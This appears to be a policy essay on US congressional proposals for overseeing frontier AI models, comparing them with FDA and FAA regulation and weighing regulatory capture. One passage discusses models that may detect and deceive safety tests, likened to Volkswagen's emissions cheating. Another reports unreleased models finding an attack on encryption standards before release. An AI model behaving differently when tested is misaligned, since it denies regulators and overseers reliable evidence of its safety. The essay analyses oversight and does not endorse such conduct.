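In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Later that month, the House science committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Permanence would protect CAISI from abolition by a future administration but would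 not by itself give it power over developers.

Obernolte then moved the oversight of frontier models from the larger draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main requirements as model reports, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers. These requirements would produce much of the evidence a regulator needs. Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June plan, that the power it wanted went beyond any existing proposal in Congress.

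Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after release in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Such an order would work well for a model that runs on its developer's computers. The bill would also give officials a clearer legal basis than the export rules they used against Fable 5.

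The Senate considered a stronger power in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction. Negotiators discussed giving developers a legal duty to take reasonable care and letting the commerce secretary ask them to prove they had met it, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A developer that the secretary didn't ask for proof could presumably launch as before.

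In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring the release of advanced models whose developers had not taken part in a federal testing programme, and they later pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators criminally and civilly liable if their AI agents hack into computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

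Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking a consensus and the president as opposed to regulation.

One disagreement is over whether a federal law should replace state laws. OpenAI wants a single national rule, which would spare developers from following several. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws years before CAISI has the tests and staff to apply a federal one. In the November essay, Amodei argued that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted both regulation and liability, because he thought neither was enough alone. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety efforts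 fall far short of what is needed, agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### How far AI resembles drugs and aircraft

A drug trial tests a defined use against a set end point, but no trial could cover everything people might ask of a frontier model, which can write a poem, advise a patient or search for software flaws. Both company plans therefore limit testing to a few catastrophic dangers. Drug approval doesn't cover every use either, because American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never assessed.

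This reply answers only part of the objection. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, so it can approve a toxic cancer drug for patients who would otherwise die. An AI regulator that tested only for danger would have no similar way to decide how much risk to accept. A model that slightly helps attackers may help defenders much more. The law would have to specify whether the regulator should count that benefit, and neither plan explains how it would do so.

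AI also lacks agreed methods of proof like those the FAA settles with a manufacturer. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself, two of the dangers OpenAI's plan covers. Even defining a reportable event can take years. In 2022, Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials had still not settled which incidents counted.

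Regulators have sometimes created the methods they needed, as the FAA does when it writes special conditions for new technology. The 1962 drug amendments made controlled trials a condition of sale when many companies were submitting little more than testimonials, but doctors already knew how to run them. The nearest AI equivalent to those trials is probably a test of hacking or of safeguards against biological misuse, where UK AISI can already measure how long experts need to break a model's protections. A law could first let an agency block releases over those dangers, then add others as the tests improve. This would leave a serious gap at first, because the law would not cover the dangers that worry many researchers most.

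AI developers also change their products far more often than aircraft makers do. Requiring a full review of every update could delay fixes for security flaws, but exempting all updates would let a developer submit a weak model and strengthen it after approval. OpenAI's plan calls for thresholds that would trigger a new evaluation. Anthropic would require a new report when a model became materially more capable in a dangerous area, or when a developer weakened its safeguards. Someone would still have to decide what counts as material, and Boeing's expansion of MCAS shows why the developer should not decide alone.

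Unlike a drug, an AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it. In September Amodei wrote that more intelligent models are "more capable of deceiving tests" and may seem safe while having serious hidden problems. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) uses this admission against his proposal, arguing that if the developers can't tell whether a model is safe, the government almost certainly can't either.

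Regulators have met a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, so regulators began testing cars on the road as well. The equivalent for AI would be to watch how a model behaves in ordinary use and to study its internal workings. Embedded evaluators could do some of this, because they would see the model at work inside the company. But Volkswagen's engineers knew about the deception, so investigators could eventually get the truth from the company, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model has misled the testers.

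If the tests are unreliable, a power to refuse a release could give false reassurance, because officials would have approved the model. Unreliable tests are also a problem when a developer decides alone. They strengthen the case for putting the burden of proof on developers, because a regulator that had to prove danger could almost never act. But they also make that burden very hard to meet, so a strict rule might stop all advanced models. People who think AI could kill everyone may welcome that result, but people who expect large medical benefits from it may not.

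AI could also cause harm before release, because an agent with internet access can damage systems outside the company that built it. A drug still in a company's laboratory endangers few people. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that it alarmed cryptographers so much that they formed an emergency review group. A regulator that examined only finished products would not have seen the models before they found the attack.

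The FDA can halt a human trial and the FAA controls test flights, so both agencies have some power before a product is approved. For AI, a letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups called for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment. *Certified Safe* and Amodei's November essay would also let the government refuse permission to train a model. Intervening earlier gives a regulator more chance to prevent harm but less evidence to justify a refusal. It also requires closer inspection, because officials can see a public launch but may not know that a company has started using a model internally.

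Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposed incident reporting would largely miss downloaded models, because it relies on the developer still being able to monitor its model in use. This is a strong reason to require review before publication. But an American refusal could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model, which Americans could then download. If foreign developers are some months behind, refusal may still allow time to repair software or prepare for an outbreak.

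### Capture and entrenchment

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that the industry shapes for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of review, especially if they had only one family of models to test, but companies making many small, customised models could not.

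Anthropic's June plan would cover only developers with large revenues or research spending, so a company with $5 million in revenue that adapts a model for dentists would be exempt. If the law used the plan's thresholds, most of the small models that worry Sacks would need no review.

Among larger developers, the biggest could still become entrenched. If testing, audits and security cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. Khan similarly compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach as it entered the frontier. Government funding or fees that rise with revenue could reduce this problem.

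The exemptions also carry safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long warned that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. Anthropic itself expects that developers may need less computing power to train dangerous models in future, and suggests that lawmakers might then add a threshold based on capabilities. Such a threshold would cover a dangerous model from a small company, but it would bring back the costs that Sacks objects to.

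Others distrust the source of the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. But Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favourably to the September essay. Their response makes it less likely that the plan would help Anthropic alone, though all the large developers might gain if it kept newcomers out.

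A company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good. Aircraft manufacturers had a commercial motive for supporting federal inspection in 1926, and inspection was still useful. Who writes the standards is a more practical question, and ARI and its allies asked Congress to make sure the government does, not AI companies.

Officials would find it hard to set standards independently because the companies have most of the expertise. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with developers and rely partly on data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous, even under a neutral law. CAISI would also need to hire people from the companies it tests, some of whom might hope to return. Khan recommends published methods, independent checks, and rules on conflicts of interest, with officials making the final decision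 on each standard. CAISI could publish its methods and still keep the test questions secret.

Libertarian critics worry more about capture by politicians. *Reason* asks why Amodei would give more power to a government that had already stopped Anthropic's models by an arbitrary and secret decision. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers free expression.

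Anthropic's June plan offers several protections against this. Lawmakers could require the agency to seek remedies in court, limit it to the four listed violations, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it in time. Under such rules, the Commerce Department could not have stopped Fable 5 for long without defending its reasons to a judge. Defenders of a licensing law can also point out that officials already restrict models without one, an arrangement Conner calls a de facto licensing system.

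These protections make the other kind of capture more likely. If the agency could not act on its own assessment of a risk, a lenient private evaluator could prevent it from acting at all, even when government engineers had found a serious danger themselves. Giving the agency more discretion would solve that problem, but would also make it easier for an administration to punish a company it disliked. Drug law accepts some risk of such abuse, because the FDA judges the evidence itself and a company can then appeal to a court.
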